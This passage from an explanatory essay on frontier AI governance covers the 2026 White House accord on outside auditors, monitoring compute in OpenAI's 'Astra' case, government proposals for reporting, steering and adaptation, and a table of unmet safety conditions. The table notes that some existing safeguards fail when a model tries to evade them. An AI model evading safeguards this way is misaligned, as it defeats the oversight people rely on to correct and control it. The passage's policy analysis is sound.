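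The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, may narrow this gap. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies must therefore choose their auditors at least a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due. The commitments are voluntary, and their value will depend on whether auditors can see unreleased systems, publish what they find and delay a project that fails.

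### How much do companies spend on safety?

Outsiders cannot properly compare the companies' spending on safety and capabilities, because the companies do not have to publish the split. The split would also be hard to calculate, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably serves both purposes.

In the Astra case, OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, or about a sixth of the combined total. This is a substantial amount to spend on safety, but it goes to watching models, not to research into how to align stronger ones. The estimate also covers only monitored work, so it does not mean that a sixth of OpenAI's budget goes to safety.

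In 2023 OpenAI promised its short-lived superintelligence team a fifth of the company's computing power, which was closer to what advocates of early preparation want. The pause in August lasted only two weeks. In Bostrom's models, the best pause is usually a few months to a few years once AGI exists, and Gan's safest plan uses a full year. Astra is not AGI in their sense, so a shorter pause may have been right, but the industry has no experience of a long one.

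### What should governments do?

Chan and colleagues propose three priorities: seeing what is happening inside AI companies, being able to steer it, and preparing society for the effects. They argue that normal policymaking would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, so governments should prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in, which is a form of if-then commitment.

Governments could learn more by requiring companies to report how fast they are automating research, who decides to use a new system internally, how people supervise it, and what goes wrong. They could also have independent experts test systems before companies use them internally, or place inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. Reporting is the easiest proposal to defend because it is useful whether or not an intelligence explosion is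 coming. Its main drawback is that it could expose trade secrets, the same concern that led Anthropic to redact much of METR's assessment. Confidential reports would reduce that risk, but the public would then have to trust whoever read them.

Steering would give governments more direct power. They could make further development conditional on adequate safeguards or limit how much capabilities increase in a given period. Data centre operators could prepare ways to pause particular research projects, and developers could run dangerous tests on networks with no outside connection. Governments could also use prizes, tax incentives or guaranteed purchases to direct AI towards safety research and neglected diseases.

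Chan and colleagues acknowledge two serious objections. Slower progress delays AI's benefits, and governments could abuse the new powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. Clear legal criteria and court review would help prevent favouritism, though courts may be too slow if progress is very fast. A limit on capability growth needs a reliable measure of capability, and the short life of the British test suggests that such a measure will be hard to maintain. Rules in one country may also move the lead to another, so the proposal includes international agreements, research on how to verify them, and war games in which officials practise responding to an explosion.

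Adaptation means preparing for effects that governments fail to prevent. Officials would need emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and a loss of control. They would also need safe ways to use AI in their own work. Chan and colleagues would also make government AI follow the law, give citizens AI tools to detect abuses, and fund medical defences against engineered diseases. Narayanan and Kapoor could support much of this, since it resembles the resilience they prefer to restrictions. But they might object to the urgency, because they expect most of society to take decades to change.

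### Are the conditions for safety met?

Astra was in some ways an easy case. Hacking ability is unusually easy to measure, OpenAI noticed it before release, and the company could tighten security within weeks. Automated AI research would be harder to handle. One of OpenAI's two signs of it appears only after months of very fast progress, and better security can't show that the successors an automated researcher builds can be trusted.

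| Condition | Is it met? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Developers notice dangerous abilities in time | Partly | OpenAI recognised Astra's, but tests become outdated quickly |
| Safeguards are ready first | Not for Critical systems | OpenAI wrote its security requirements after Astra existed |
| Developers will stop if they are not ready | For weeks, so far | OpenAI paused some work, but Anthropic will not commit to stopping alone |
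| Outsiders can check | Barely | The British institute can test models, but mandatory audits in Illinois start only in 2028 |
| Rivals face the same limits | No | Company frameworks differ, and no treaty covers frontier AI |
| People know how to align a superintelligence | No | Existing safeguards are for much weaker systems, and some already fail when a model tries to evade them |
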